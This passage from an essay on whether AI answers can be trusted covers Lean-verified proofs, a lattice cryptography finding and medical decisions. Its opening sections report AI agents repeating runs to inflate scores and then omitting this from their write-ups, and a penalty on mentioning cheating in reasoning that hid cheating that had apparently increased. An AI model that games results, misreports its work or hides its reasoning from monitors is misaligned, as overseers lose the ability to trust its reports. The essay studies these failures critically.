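Someone who monitored this run by counting mentions would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by a quarter. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

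The summary a model writes afterwards can be even less reliable. In Epoch AI's experiment, two agents that had not seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous measure, but only 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable's technique did not help. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs so that some would score higher by luck, then reported the inflated results. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both agents described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on.

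Epoch AI found this out by reading the agents' records. Fable had written that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. So written reasoning can be very informative, at least when training has not taught a model to leave things out. But *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, reports that models often misreport their work with no plan to deceive in their reasoning. The reasoning may contain little more than a statement that they will now summarise what they did. The study leaves open whether this is deception or a bad habit.

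A defender of the fifth premise can point out that people also give reasons that were not their real ones, and that this often doesn't matter. If a model's answer includes a warning that two medicines interact and a quotation from the leaflet, the patient can check the leaflet, however the model produced the answer. But when users can't assess the reasons and take their mere presence as a sign of care, a long explanation is about as reliable a guide as a witness's confident manner.

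### Who pays for a mistake?

Deuteronomy prescribed death for false prophets, and an expert who lies under oath can go to prison. A model that recommends a dangerous dose is not fined or stripped of a licence. Lange sees this as an advantage, because a system without social or economic pressures may have fewer conflicts of interest than a human expert. A surgeon who earns more by operating does have such a conflict. But the company that built the system chose what its training rewarded, and it may profit when users like the answers. Epoch AI's agents also inflated their scores even though nobody was paying them.

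One remedy is to hold a person or company responsible for the AI's advice. A doctor who approves an AI prescription risks losing their licence, and a company may have to pay damages. This improves the advice only if whoever would be punished can prevent the mistake. A doctor who sees one prescription in ten can't prevent most of the errors in the other nine, and may just become someone to blame.

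An AI's lack of a stake in being right also matters less than it first seems. Fear of disgrace or hell did not stop people from forging hadith, and critics caught careless transmitters mainly by comparing their reports with other people's. That comparison works just as well on an AI's claims.

### What people can do to a model but not to a witness

A model can answer a thousand test questions in an afternoon, which few living experts would agree to do and which nobody could ask of al-Zuhri after he died in 742. A tester can also change one detail, such as the patient's age in a medical question, or remove a hint, then ask again to see whether the answer changes. Courts can't do this with a witness, because the witness remembers the first question. However, the thousand answers still come from one source, and even models from different companies share many errors.

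Researchers can also record a model's internal activity as it answers and alter that activity to see what changes, which nobody can do with a prophet. These experiments can reveal influences that the model's written reasoning leaves out, but they do not yet give users a reliable way to tell a true answer from a false one.

The biggest advantage is that a computer can check some claims directly. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in the programming language Lean precisely enough for a small program to confirm every step, whoever wrote it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof.

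A reader still has to know what the computer has proved. If a file defines "prime number" so badly that no number qualifies, every statement in that file about all primes is true, and Lean will accept the proofs. Xena therefore recommends some tests before anyone relies on Lean code that AI wrote. *Formal Papers*, Google DeepMind's collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, likewise says that people need to check whether the formal statements match the original ones.

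### A proof about lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found the results, and the computer program Lean had checked the proofs. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that AI models had also compared the formal statements with the papers.

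One paper proves that a quantum computer could attack certain lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices of this type, and ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare. Someone who read only the theorem might have concluded that the standards were broken.

A panel of cryptographers had been studying the results since 16 November, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives their view that the standards are not broken. The theorem describes how the number of operations an attack needs grows with n, the size of each structured part of the lattice. When n goes from 256 to 1,024, 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴, while n raised to the power log₂ n rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰. The number of operations for the new attack grows in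 roughly the second way, but further factors put it far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ even for the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also keep n at 256 and become more secure by adding more parts, so the attack's improvement as n grows doesn't apply to them directly.

The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. It also suggested combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery is less likely to break them all. This advice does not follow from the theorem, because it depends on how quickly researchers will improve the attack and on what the alternatives are, and Lean cannot check either. The cryptographers, too, used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate the computing resources it needs.

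Another discovery is harder for outsiders to check. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government but had not published the details, so the public has only their testimony. The older methods of vetting are useful here. Two competitors report similar findings, and both say they are moving their own systems to new encryption by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned, which is expensive. Both also gain from a reputation for powerful models, but that would be a poor reason to rebuild their own security.

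### From a correct answer to a sound decision

Pesce distinguishes verification, which shows that an answer meets a stated requirement, from discernment, which is knowing what the answer means and whether it was worth asking for. A proof checker can verify a proof however intelligent its author, but it can't provide discernment. Pesce calls the move from an accurate answer to a right action "a step no evaluation can reach". Croesus, for example, received an accurate prediction and misread it.

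Researchers can test what people do with AI answers. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used whatever sources they normally would. Some left out symptoms when describing the problem, and some did not pick out the right suggestion from the model's reply. Newer models may ask better questions, but researchers could not find that out by testing the models alone.

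A patient who understands a correct answer still has to decide what to do. Suppose an AI system correctly tells the patient with the shadow on her lung that she has a 30% chance of cancer. If it is cancer, operating now instead of waiting would give her six more years. If it is a scar, the operation would leave her short of breath, which she thinks is as bad as losing one year. On average, she would gain 1.8 years (0.3 × 6) from the operation and lose the equivalent of 0.7 years (0.7 × 1), so she should have it. A professional singer given the same correct answer might think the loss of breath as bad as losing five years. Her average loss would be 3.5 years (0.7 × 5), which is more than the 1.8 years she would gain, so she should wait.
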